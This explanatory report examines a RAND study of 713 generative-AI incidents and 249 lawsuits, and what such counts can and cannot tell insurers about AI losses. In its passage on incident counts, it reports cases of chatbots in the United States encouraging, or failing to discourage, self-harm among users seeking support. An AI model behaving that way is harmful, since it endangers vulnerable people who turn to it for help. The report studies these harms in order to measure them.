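# The study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits, and what it tells insurers

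## The study and the insurance terms it uses

*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* is a study of how insurers are responding to the losses that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or helps to cause. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson wrote it for RAND, a nonprofit research institution in the United States, which published it on 16 September 2026. They begin by noting that companies are rapidly putting AI into customer service, job screening, coding and fraud detection, while the market for insuring the resulting losses remains fragmented.

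Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, says the study is meant for insurers, reinsurers (who insure the insurers), brokers (who find cover for clients), managing general agents (who underwrite on an insurer's behalf) and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which US state regulators coordinate. Two RAND units, the Institute for Civil Justice and the Feinberg Center for Catastrophic Risk Management and Compensation, did the work together. Hinton takes the Feinberg Center's name as a clue to how serious RAND considers the risk. Romanosky had just co-written a report on cyber insurance, which RAND published at the end of August.

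*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026), published in the trade paper Insurance Business on 1 October, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Both counts are RAND's; Hinton had reported them, with a breakdown of each, on 18 September. They cover only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video.

Romanosky and Robinson drew on AI incidents, US lawsuits, enacted state laws, and insurance filings from the admitted market. An AI incident is a reported event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. The 713 incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and the lawsuits come from the Database of AI Litigation. State laws are relevant because a new legal duty can give people a new ground on which to sue. The admitted market consists of insurers that hold a state licence and file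 their policy wording with the state's regulator, so outsiders can read what those insurers have agreed or refused to cover.

Misinformation and deepfakes (synthetic images, audio or video that imitate real people) account for 84% of the incidents. Intellectual property accounts for 60% of the lawsuits, mostly complaints about how AI companies trained their models. Businesses that only use AI built by someone else barely appear, and Sellers told brokers that this was the news for their own clients. Most insurers have taken no position on AI. Their policies neither mention nor exclude it, so they may have to pay for AI losses that nobody had in mind when drafting them. The industry calls this silent AI cover. RAND inferred the size of this group by elimination, after identifying the insurers that had filed exclusions.

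The 713 incidents and the 249 lawsuits come from different databases, and the lawsuits are not the subset of incidents that reached a court. The largest categories in the two databases overlap little. A faked video of a politician seldom leads to a copyright suit, and a novelist's suit over the copying of books for training may never appear in a catalogue of harmful AI outputs.

### What a loss history is

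None of the study's four bodies of evidence is a record of claims that insurers have paid. Insurers ordinarily call such a record a loss history, and they use the past claims and their cost to estimate future claims. Car insurance is a useful example because its records go back many years and the events are familiar.

An insurer's exposure is the number of insured units that could have had a loss. For car insurance, the usual unit is the car year, which is one car insured for twelve months or two cars for six months each. Frequency is the number of claims divided by the exposure. A textbook from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2001), a professional body for actuaries in property and liability insurance, gives the example of an insurer that covers 32,458 car years in 2001 and receives 814 claims for accidents in that year. Dividing 814 by 32,458 gives a frequency of 25.08 claims per 1,000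 car years. If the same 814 claims had come from only 10,000 car years, the frequency would have been above 81 and each car more than three times as risky to insure, so an insurer can't judge the risk from the number of claims alone.

Severity is the average cost of a claim. Frequency multiplied by severity gives the average loss per insured car per year. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's guide *Auto insurance* describes this figure as the average cost of insuring a vehicle for a year before administrative costs. The insurer adds its expenses and a margin to set the premium.

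The table shows why both numbers are needed. It uses preliminary US data for April 2023 to March 2024 from Verisk's *2024 Executive Insights* (2024), a digest by a company that collects insurers' claims records. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Type of car cover | Claims per 100 car years | Average claim | Average loss per car year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive (theft, hail, fire and the like) | 6.4 | $2,191 | about $140 |
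| Collision | 4.5 | $7,155 | about $322 |
| Liability for damage to others' property | 2.6 | $5,844 | about $152 |
| Liability for injury to others | 0.7 | $25,118 | about $176 |

Comprehensive claims are the most common car insurance claims and cost the least per car. Injury claims are about a ninth as common but cost the insurer more in total. Misinformation and deepfakes are likewise the most common AI incidents, but an insurer cannot tell from their frequency whether they are expensive.

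Trends in frequency alone can mislead in the same way. A year earlier, collision frequency was 5.0 claims per 100 car years and the average claim was $6,123, for a loss of about $306 per car year. Frequency then fell by a tenth, but the loss per car year still rose because repairs and write-offs became more expensive. An insurer that watched only the number of crashes would have cut its prices while its losses per car were rising.

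A good loss history also lets an insurer tell its customers apart. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Collision coverage* (2025) compares losses by class and size of vehicle for recent model years, so an insurer can charge the owner of a costly sports car more than the owner of a family saloon. Insurers also log both the date of an accident and the date they heard of it, so they can assign a late claim to the year of the accident. The gap is usually days for a dented bumper but can be years for a disputed liability, which makes the latest years of any loss history look cheaper than they will turn out to be.

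By this standard, the phrase "first loss history" in the Insurance Business headline overstates what the study offers. The study counts 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, but many of the incidents may never lead to an insurance claim, and neither count comes with the number of firms or users that could have suffered the same thing and did not.

### Why a new risk starts without one

Part of the explanation is time. Allianz Commercial, which insures large companies, is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros and expects the cases it cites to cost the industry about $100 million in total. But AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers in its current claims data, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk and are only the tip* (2026). Allianz argues that this data understates the true exposure. It may be right, though as an insurer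 it has an obvious interest in the argument.

Exposure is a harder problem. Car insurers have an agreed unit, the car year, but for AI the unit could be a firm, a user, a model or a single answer from a chatbot. The choice matters a great deal. If the unit is a firm, a retailer whose chatbot answers ten thousand customers a day counts the same as an accountant who uses the same model to tidy up letters. Insurers do not even share a definition of AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* compares two current policy forms, one defining AI by its "human-defined objectives" and the other by its degree of autonomy and capacity to adapt. Car insurers pool their claims into one record, but two insurers with such different wordings would struggle to do so.

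Past claims may also be of little use for predicting AI losses. Cars change slowly enough that insurers can use last year's crashes to help predict next year's, and where costs drift, as they did for collision cover, insurers can track the change. The Actuary's *Insights*, an article on the insurability of generative AI, rates the predictability of losses as low because they can arise from one-off interactions that nobody foresaw. A company may also replace the model behind its product several times during a single policy year, and the insurer would then be pricing a system for which it has no claims data.

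The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, assessed generative AI against the Berliner framework, nine criteria that the industry has used for decades to judge whether a risk is insurable. It found that generative AI fails three of the criteria and strains five more. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cites this assessment and concludes that insurers are withdrawing from AI risk when they could be setting the terms for insuring it.

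The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect such worries to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that existing liability policies already cover AI liability without naming it, and that affirmative AI cover, meaning wording that expressly promises to pay for stated AI losses, will grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber cover also began with small pieces of specialised wording and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Cyber insurers too had no reliable history to model from, as Econofact notes in its own comparison, so the precedent shows that a market can form before the data are good. It doesn't show how many policyholders will end up in disputes over old wording in the meantime. RAND is more concerned about those disputes than Abraham and Sharkey are, because it thinks a policy's silence on AI keeps cover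 possible but makes disputes more likely.

For now, insurers can use tests in place of loss history. They often underwrite AI policies by running simulations of how frequently a model makes errors, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. These simulations can give a rough estimate of frequency, but they help less with severity, because the cost of a wrong answer depends on who acted on it and what they did next.

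### Insurance lines, developers and deployers

Insurers keep their records by line, or class of policy, and AI risks fall under several lines. General liability insurance pays when a business injures other people or damages their property, and for certain other wrongs, such as defamation in advertising. Cyber insurance covers data breaches and attacks on computer systems. Crime insurance covers theft and fraud, sometimes including cases where a swindler persuades an employee to send money. Directors' and officers' liability insurance, or D&O, protects executives when shareholders or regulators pursue them over how they managed the company. Product liability insurance covers claims over defective goods. Professional liability insurance, also known as errors and omissions, covers claims over bad advice or faulty services, and there is a technology version for firms that sell software and other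 technical services.

One technology can therefore produce losses across an insurer's lines of business. If a fraudster clones the finance director's voice and persuades a clerk to make a bank transfer, the loss may fall under crime or cyber cover. If executives exaggerate what their company's AI can do and the share price collapses, shareholders sue and the claim falls under D&O cover. Allianz's examples include that kind of securities suit and accidents that claimants blame on defective AI safety systems in vehicles. Those vehicle systems are generally not generative AI, so RAND's counts may leave out some of the costliest claims an insurer has seen so far.

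Filing claims by line of insurance also hides AI losses from insurers. They record a fraud that used a synthetic voice on the telephone like any other fraud, unless someone asks about the voice and writes down the answer. To help with this, Allianz has proposed a common vocabulary that sorts losses by the part AI played. A "direct" loss is one caused by the AI system's own output. In an "AI-related" loss, AI matters but the trouble comes from the business around it, as with exaggerated claims to shareholders. An "AI-accelerated" loss is one in which AI helps a criminal. In an "AI-dependency" loss, something unrelated to AI goes wrong and the damage grows because the company can no longer do the work without AI. Even a large loss of this last type might never enter a database of AI incidents.

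Who bears a loss also depends on the company's place in the AI supply chain. A developer builds an AI model or system, and a deployer uses someone else's AI in its own business. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a developer, and a travel agency that runs its customer-service chatbot on Claude is a deployer. Developers and deployers face different claims. Authors and publishers sue developers for copying their work into training data. A customer might sue the travel agency because its chatbot misstated the refund rules, or a rejected applicant might sue an employer over a biased screening tool. Some companies are both developer and deployer, such as a software firm that adapts a model it bought and sells the result under its own name.

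AI developers and the businesses that use their models also need different amounts of cover. Insurers that specialise in AI told the Hindustan Times that the biggest AI companies may face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Those insurers sell this kind of cover, so their estimate deserves some caution, but it far exceeds the $50 million maximum offered by Munich Re, one of the few insurers with a policy against model errors. A travel agency doesn't need billions in cover, but it does need to know whether its ordinary general liability or cyber policy will cover its chatbot's mistakes. It can learn very little about that from copyright suits against the company that built the model.

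## How the 713 incidents were collected and sorted

RAND took its 713 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors build mainly from news stories. Under the database's editors' guide, cited by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, an entry can be any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. An insurer would use a narrower definition, because an entry requires neither proof of what happened nor an actual loss. Most entry titles contain "reportedly" or "purportedly". Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the entries added from May to July 2026. One of them, Incident 1502, is an attempted fraud over WhatsApp in which scammers used live deepfake video to pose as the chief executive of a company called Veriff.

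### From an event to an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI had a part in it, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. Each filter removes some of the harms that passed the previous one. If half passed each filter (an invented rate, for illustration), fewer than two in a hundred harms would become entries.

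Incident 1485 concerns a woman in Guelph, Ontario, who lost $14,000 in a cryptocurrency scam that used a deepfake of the YouTube star MrBeast. A case like hers passes the filters easily because the victim knows she has lost money, the fake celebrity suggests that AI was used, and the case makes a story for a local newspaper. A firm that loses the same sum to a cloned voice on the phone may never learn that the voice was synthetic, and if it does, it has reasons to keep quiet.

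After a journalist reports an incident, someone has to submit the story to the database. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, or about 40 each. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some run keyword searches or use machine translation to cover other languages. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that most of the top contributors come from civil society and that the public databases have so far received little support from industry or government.

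The percentage of AI harms that reach a reporting system is unknown. For comparison, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most of those reports come from one central system, and at least ten others fill in gaps.

Human editors then decide whether a submission describes a distinct event and whether the database already has it. They combine several articles about one event into a single entry, as Booth (2026) explains in the TIME magazine article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that helps by suggesting which existing incidents a new report may belong to. The database also recognises "variants", events that resemble an earlier incident in their causes, harms and type of system. An editor's judgement can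 therefore affect whether a scam nearly identical to earlier ones gets its own entry.

Classification is the last step before researchers use the data. The database covers incidents involving chatbots, cars and face recognition but has no single comprehensive scheme for sorting them, which makes trends hard to see. Simon Mylius, an affiliate of the research group MIT FutureTech, and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to label each entry's type of harm and severity from the news reports behind it. The results appear in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. According to Booth, the team has yet to validate the method fully. Mengesha and colleagues ran a small check on a similar tool of their own and found that its decisions differed from those of human assessors no more than the humans differed among themselves. The check covered only two questions, and they give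 the result little statistical weight.

### What RAND kept

RAND kept only the incidents in this database that involve generative AI. The database's incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, so 713 incidents would be about 44% of its contents. This excludes robotaxi collisions, wrongful arrests after false facial-recognition matches, and algorithms that allegedly helped landlords fix rents. All of these appear in Atherton's roundup, and any of them could lead to an insurance claim.

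RAND put 84% of the incidents, or 599, under misinformation and deepfakes. Misinformation here covers false, deceptive or manipulative content, according to Hinton. Hinton does not break down the other 114 incidents (16%) or give a start or end date for the 713, but does report RAND's caution that the work of confirming incidents in such databases remains incomplete.

RAND also uses six root causes to classify both incidents and lawsuits: model error, security vulnerabilities, information and copyright violations, violations of civil and personal rights, fraud and deception by malicious users, and bad governance by managers. The 84% figure instead groups incidents by what the AI produced. A faked video may be the work of a fraudster, a political campaign or a schoolboy, and the difference would matter a good deal to an insurer.

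RAND's 84% probably includes a fair number of invented citations and quotations as well as deepfakes. On a plain reading of RAND's definition, a legal brief that cites non-existent cases counts as false content. Atherton's roundup sorts 148 new entries into ten themes, and 117 entries remain after removing the three themes that mostly concern other kinds of AI (vehicles and robots, decisions by public bodies, and pricing and employment). Scams, political influence operations, sexual images and other misuse of synthetic media account for 76 of the 117, or 65%. Adding the 19 entries on failures in formal records, mostly invented citations and quotations, raises the share to 81%, close to RAND's figure. The comparison is rough because the themes are Atherton's and one quarter may not resemble the whole database.

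### Why other counts differ

There are several other counts of AI incidents. Researchers at Cybernews, a technology news site, found 346 incidents for 2025 in the same database, according to Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety*. IT-Online cites Allianz Commercial for three annual totals from MIT's tracker. The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has by far the largest total.

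| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database | 713 |
| Cybernews | All incidents in that database for 2025 | 346 |
| MIT tracker | All incidents for 2023, 2024 and 2025 | 179, 307 and 453 |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards that software finds in the news, to 21 November 2026 | about 19,273 |

Cybernews and the MIT tracker both draw on the AI Incident Database, yet their totals for 2025 differ by more than 100. Timing probably explains much of the gap. Editors keep adding old events for years, and about 40 of the 148 entries in Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 date from 2025. A count of 2025 incidents made in January 2026 would therefore be lower than one made that autumn. Car insurers have the same problem with claims that are reported late, but they have decades of experience with how long the delays tend to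 be.

Cybernews classed 179 of its 346 incidents (52%) as deepfakes. (The match with MIT's total for 2023 is a coincidence.) The deepfake share is well below RAND's 84% because Cybernews counted every kind of AI and excluded false content that impersonates nobody from its deepfake group. It also counted 132 cases of fraud, 107 of which used deepfakes, so 204 incidents (59%) involved a deepfake, a fraud or both.

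The OECD's total is much larger because software compiles it. A news-monitoring service supplies clusters of articles about AI, and a language model classifies each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, even if it has caused no harm. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two databases in spring 2026, the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. The hazards the OECD monitor added in November included a protest outside Anthropic's stock-market launch and Google's plan to put computing satellites into orbit, neither of which gave insurers a loss to pay for.

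Some entries that the monitor does label as incidents are also doubtful. OECD software filed a long outage of Microsoft's office services as an AI incident, even though its published reasoning included Microsoft's denial that AI had caused the failure. The software also groups articles only within a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit or follow-up story that appears a month later may become a second incident. It picks up trend pieces too. For example, the OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) is one entry for an article about a whole year of deepfakes.

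Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and trend pieces, three individual cases remained.

These differences also affect growth figures. Booth reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The MIT tracker's annual totals imply growth of about 59% a year from 2023 to 2025. Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, compared four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits and found growth of between 29.7% and 62.2% a year. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, Eling attributes the growth to reporting habits, wider use of AI and changes in database coverage, as well as to underlying risk, and warns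 against reading the rates as estimates of insured losses.

The OECD monitor is growing even faster in absolute terms. It went from about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026, by the OECD's count, to about 19,273 on 21 November. That is about 24 a day, compared with one or two a day for the AI Incident Database. But the OECD also says that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI, so at least some of the rise is due to journalists writing more about AI.

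### Is it misinformation or malicious use?

RAND's summary lists "the dominance of misinformation incidents" among its key findings. Eight months earlier, Booth reported that misinformation incidents fell in 2025, while incidents in which malicious actors used AI had risen eightfold since 2022. Booth's figures came from MIT's labels on the same database that RAND used. The findings seem to conflict because RAND and MIT mean different things by misinformation.

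MIT's scheme classifies false information by intent, while RAND's category, as Hinton describes it, contains no test of intent. Under MIT's definitions, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, false information counts as misinformation when an AI system generates or spreads it inadvertently, for example if a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund rules. Deliberate deception goes under "malicious actors and misuse", which has one subcategory for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation and another that includes large disinformation campaigns.

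The Guelph scam, for example, is fraud under MIT's definitions, because somebody impersonated a trusted figure for money. RAND's definitions place it under misinformation and deepfakes, because the video was false and imitated a real person. Cybernews would count it as both a deepfake and a fraud, and Atherton puts it under scams. A faked video of a politician belongs to MIT's disinformation subcategory but to RAND's main category. Sexual deepfakes of classmates, which few people would ordinarily call misinformation, are a form of targeted manipulation in MIT's scheme, alongside financial scams.

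RAND's 599 incidents can easily contain both a shrinking number of accidental machine errors and a fast-growing number of deliberate fakes. The database's page about MIT's scheme covers 988 incidents, of which 109 (11%) are misinformation and 193 are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. In a fuller version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Repository attributes 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025 to malicious actors. Of the 426 incidents it attributes to malicious actors, 329 are fraud, scams and manipulation.

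So both findings can be right, but MIT's is more useful to an insurer because it separates errors from scams, while RAND's single percentage combines them. A chatbot's error may lead to a claim against the business that deployed it, while the victim of a scam would look for cover against crime. MIT's labels may be wrong in some cases, though, because a language model assigned them and it is sometimes hard to tell an error from a deception in a news report.

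### What the counts leave out

News interest affects the counts in two opposing ways. Journalists report more incidents when the public pays more attention to AI, so the count rises with AI use even if AI has become no more dangerous. But as AI becomes routine, each failure is less newsworthy. A chatbot inventing a court case was a national story in 2023 and is now an ordinary embarrassment. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on how to build an insurance market for AI, offers the suspicion that the second effect heavily outweighs the first. If so, the databases miss a growing share of incidents, and the true rise is steeper than the recorded one. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to correct for it.

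Editors' effort varies too. Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025 covers 101 new entries. The next two quarters brought 108 by Atherton's count and 109 by the following roundup, and May to July 2026 brought 148. Part of that last increase, of more than a third, came from extra searching rather than more AI harm. Reports of faked media around an election in Kosovo had led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards through earlier cases. That search produced 14 of the quarter's 25 entries on political influence, by a count of the titles. Atherton warns against reading such clusters, or the themes themselves, as measures of how often harms occur. The Kosovo incidents are still real, and few people outside the country would have heard of them without the search.

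Kosovo is also an exception to the usual pattern. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which studies 1,901 incidents, notes that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large AI companies in the English-speaking world. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children from three public databases, reports that all three rely mostly on English-language sources. They also favour sudden and alarming events. A child's gradual slide into dependence on a chatbot seldom includes a single event that a reporter could cover. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a country where few speak English. The harm may be widespread, but no single victim can afford to pursue it, and the lender may replace the model before anyone has described the pattern.

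The number of entries is also a poor measure of harm, because one entry can cover one person or thousands. The chat service Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 users, and that is one entry, as is the Guelph woman's loss. To show how this affects a trend, Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots in the United States respond badly to people who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Some of the twelve were summaries covering many people, so the harms behind them numbered between 10,014 and 110,025.

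They then estimated the same harm from usage figures and from OpenAI's published data on its models' responses. Conversations that went badly rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. All conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. The estimate relies on the large assumption that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Still, entries rose sixfold in a year when the risk per conversation appears to have fallen by almost half.

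The same method did not work for deepfake scams. Fraudsters do not disclose how many people they target, and failed attempts mostly go unreported, so Mengesha and colleagues could not say whether the risk to each potential victim was rising or falling. This makes RAND's count harder to use for pricing, because these scams make up a large part of the incidents the database now records.

The counts also don't measure how much money was lost, because each incident counts once whatever the sum. Only eight of the 148 titles in Atherton's roundup include a sum. The smallest is about $2,000, which a resident of Indore in India lost to a synthetic voice that imitated a relative. The largest is $75 million, the proceeds of scam networks linked to one software platform, but the title doesn't give the number of victims or the share of the loss that depended on AI.

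*Whose Risks Count?* matches incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In many cases the match shows something about what a company chose to mention, but it doesn't show how much the incident cost. If a filing omitted the relevant risk, the incident may have cost the company nothing, or it may have cost an amount that the company never disclosed.

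## How the 249 lawsuits were collected and what they allege

A lawsuit is more like an insurance claim than a news report is, because it has a named defendant and usually a demand for money. RAND took its 249 lawsuits from the Database of AI Litigation at George Washington University. According to GW Today's *A Database from GW Law Informs Users on Litigation Relating to AI*, Robert Brauneis, a law professor there, enters the cases with his students' help, and users can suggest others through a link on the site.

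The editors add a case as soon as they hear of the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, whether or not a judge ever publishes a decision. The inclusion rule on the database's home page, GW Ethical Tech Initiative's *DAIL*, is broad. It covers hiring and credit algorithms, criminal sentencing, accidents with self-driving cars, and some data-protection cases that may not involve AI directly. It excludes suits over patents on AI technology but includes patent cases about whether an AI can be an inventor.

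RAND limited its collection to generative AI, which should exclude most cases on hiring, credit and driving. It is not always obvious which cases involve generative AI. Lawyers often cite Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, a suit over the training of a legal research tool, alongside generative AI cases, but Hinton points out that the judge expressly said it did not involve generative AI.

Of the 249 lawsuits, 150 (60%) allege that a developer infringed intellectual property or trained a model improperly. The other 99 (40%) make different claims, including that a chatbot's answers hurt somebody. Hinton doesn't break the cases down further or give dates, courts or outcomes. RAND calls the cases US lawsuits in its summary, while Hinton refers to federal records. A purely federal count would miss some of the most serious injury claims, which are in state courts.

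Outcomes matter even more to an insurer. A count of complaints gives the same weight to a suit that a judge dismisses within months as to the authors' suit against Anthropic, which settled for $1.5 billion. *AI Litigation Roundup* (Ryan, Baptista and Lee, 2026) calls that the largest copyright settlement in US history.

### How rival counts rank the claims

Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, and Testudo, a start-up that sells AI liability insurance, counted more than 700 generative AI suits in the United States from 2020 to 2025. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) lists the most common claims as patent infringement (11.9%), copyright infringement (11.2%) and personal injury (10.2%). Personal injury here means privacy violations and misuse of personal data, not physical harm. Hill and Pocock's *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*,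 the source of these figures, concludes that businesses need explicit protection against AI liabilities, which Testudo sells.

Patent and copyright suits together make up 23% of the Gallagher Re count, far below RAND's 60% for intellectual property. The two counts may not differ much on copyright, though. Copyright's 11.2% share of 700 suits is about 78 suits. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI, ChatGPT, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Midjourney* (2024), a running list of copyright suits against AI companies, had reached 65 on 5 December 2025. So copyright's share of the Gallagher Re count is low mostly because the total is so large.

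Patent suits account for only about 83 of the 700, and removing them would raise copyright's share to 12.7%. The three leading claims cover just a third of the total, so Testudo probably counts as generative AI litigation many disputes that Brauneis and his students leave out or never hear of. Testudo sells insurance against such suits, which gives it a reason to prefer the wider definition.

RAND's 150 is about twice the 78, partly because RAND counted later. The running list grew from 51 suits on 16 September 2025 to 65 on 5 December, and at that pace it would have reached about 115 by the time RAND published. Besides copyright, RAND's category includes other intellectual property and improper training.

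AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026), which summarises a legal analysis from April 2026, gives another count, of 168 cases in federal district courts. OpenAI is a defendant in 71 of them (42%). Filings in this set rose 327%, from 22 in 2024 to 94 in 2025, while Testudo put the increase for that year at 137%.

In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) counted judges' written opinions instead of complaints. They searched a US government archive for federal opinions that mention artificial intelligence in the first ten pages. After removing 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, they had 559, dating from 2006 to April 2026. A language model sorted most of them by topic, and the researchers checked a sample of 50 by hand. Intellectual property was the most common topic, at 28.79%.

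That percentage was calculated from a total of 469 opinions, not 559. The 559 include 217 opinions about AI as a tool in litigation, typically because a party had filed documents written by AI. A total of 469 would include only 127 of these, so somebody may have transposed the first two digits. These opinions concern conduct in court, and excluding them leaves 342 on either total. Intellectual property accounts for 135 of those 342, or 39.5%.

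Even so, most of the 135 differ in kind from the disputes RAND counted. In 96 of them, an owner of AI technology is suing a competitor or a user, for example over patents on AI dashboard cameras. Only 29 are between people whose work or data went into an AI system and the system's owner, as when music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics. Generative AI appears in only 44 of the 342 opinions.

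| Source | What it counts | Total | Share on intellectual property |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Generative AI suits, without disputes over AI patents | 249 | 60% |
| Hill and Pocock | Generative AI suits, 2020 to 2025 | over 700 | 23% (patent and copyright only) |
| Yu and Hutson | Federal opinions on any kind of AI, without those on AI as a litigation tool | 342 | 39.5% |

Patents rank first in one count and are absent from another because the counts have different rules about what to include. Results also depend on whether a count uses complaints or opinions. An opinion exists only after a judge has ruled in writing, so a count of opinions leaves out new suits and those that settle early, while one long suit can produce several opinions. The New York Times's suit against OpenAI, for instance, led to substantial rulings in April 2025 and August 2026 and is still ongoing.

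### Which harms reach a judge

Yu and Hutson also compared the opinions in their study with the AI Incident Database. They used MIT's labels for the incidents, and one person matched those labels to the topics of the opinions. The table shows the shares of opinions recalculated on a base of 342.

| Type of harm | Share of incidents | Share of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Failures and limitations of AI systems | 26.4% | no matching topic |
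| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 19.5% | spread over several topics |
| Discrimination and unequal performance | 14.9% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 8.5% | no matching topic |
| Privacy and security | 7.7% | 12.6% |
| Intellectual property | 0.2% | 39.5% |

The smaller gaps may come from how incident labels were matched to legal claims. A sexual deepfake, for example, is one incident under one label, but the victim's lawyer might plead it as a privacy violation, a consumer protection violation and a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence). That can't explain the gap for intellectual property, which is far too large. The closest incident label, on the devaluation of human effort, has two incidents, compared with 135 opinions on intellectual property. Outsiders seldom see a company copy books for training, so the first news story may well be about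 the lawsuit. Some of those stories do enter the database. According to Voice&Data, the 35 entries for 2025 that name ChatGPT include copyright disputes in German courts.

Consumer protection is the other large topic in court, with 86 opinions, or 25%. It includes cases over exaggerated claims about AI, such as the Federal Trade Commission's action against Click Profit, a business that said it used AI to pick profitable products to sell online. A company can mislead its customers or shareholders about its AI without any AI system going wrong, so there may be no incident to record.

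### Why most incidents never become lawsuits

The victim of a deepfake scam often has nobody to sue. Voice&Data describes a woman in Florida who lost $15,000 to a scam that used a clone of her daughter's voice, and a British widow who lost about £500,000 to fraudsters posing as the actor Jason Momoa. Such fraudsters are usually anonymous and may live in another country. A victim who wanted to sue the company whose software made the voice would first have to identify that company, and most entries in the incident database name no AI system. A novelist who finds her book in a training set can sue more easily, because the defendant is a well-known company with money.

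Plaintiffs must also show a loss of their own. Federal courts require a concrete injury, a condition known as standing, and negligence law generally requires that the harm has already happened. An attempted fraud like the Veriff one can enter the incident database, but if it causes no loss, it seldom gives anyone a claim for damages. A faked video of a politician may mislead thousands of voters, none of whom could put a figure on the harm. Yu and Hutson point out that plaintiffs in discrimination cases often also have to prove that the defendant intended to discriminate, which is hard when an opaque algorithm made the selection.

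Some statutes ease the plaintiff's burden. US copyright law lets a court award damages within a set range for each work, so an author may not need to prove lost sales. An Illinois law lets people sue over the collection of their facial geometry, and 23 of the 25 opinions on face recognition and similar systems involve privacy. The League of Women Voters of New Hampshire sued in federal court over a political deepfake, automated calls in a synthetic version of Joe Biden's voice. It relied on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which Congress passed in 1991, long before cheap voice cloning existed. Yu and Hutson conclude that what federal courts decide about AI depends more on which claims existing law recognises than on where the harm occurs.

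Other laws stop a case before a judge considers the harm. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online platforms from liability for what other people post. In Force v. Facebook, an appeals court held that Section 230 barred a suit over the recommendation of content linked to terrorist attacks, so the court did not decide whether the algorithm had contributed to the attacks.

Contracts can have the same effect, because many terms of service require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator. A dispute that begins in arbitration appears in none of the counts above, though a complaint still counts as a lawsuit if the customer sues anyway and a judge sends the case to arbitration. When a lawsuit settles, the complaint stays on the record, but the amount is usually not public. Insurers may have to pay settlements and arbitration awards as well as judgments, so a count of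 lawsuits leaves out some of the claims they will receive and doesn't show what many others cost.

Part of the gap may close over time. Yu and Hutson suggest that generative AI has not been in wide use long enough for many disputes to reach a federal opinion.

### The smaller categories

Ryan and colleagues, lawyers at Jones Walker, survey the main kinds of AI litigation as of late August 2026. They still rank copyright first by number of suits and by money at stake, but most of their survey concerns other claims. The survey covers every kind of AI, so some of these suits probably fall outside RAND's 249.

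Defamation suits have had little success so far. In Walters v. OpenAI, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 over a false statement generated by ChatGPT. The ruling is narrow because the person who received the statement knew it was false and never passed it on. Two suits against Google allege facts that are harder to defend against. In one, a man says Google's models generated false accusations that he had committed sexual abuse. In the other, a lighting business says Google showed the public a search summary stating that a state attorney general was suing it.

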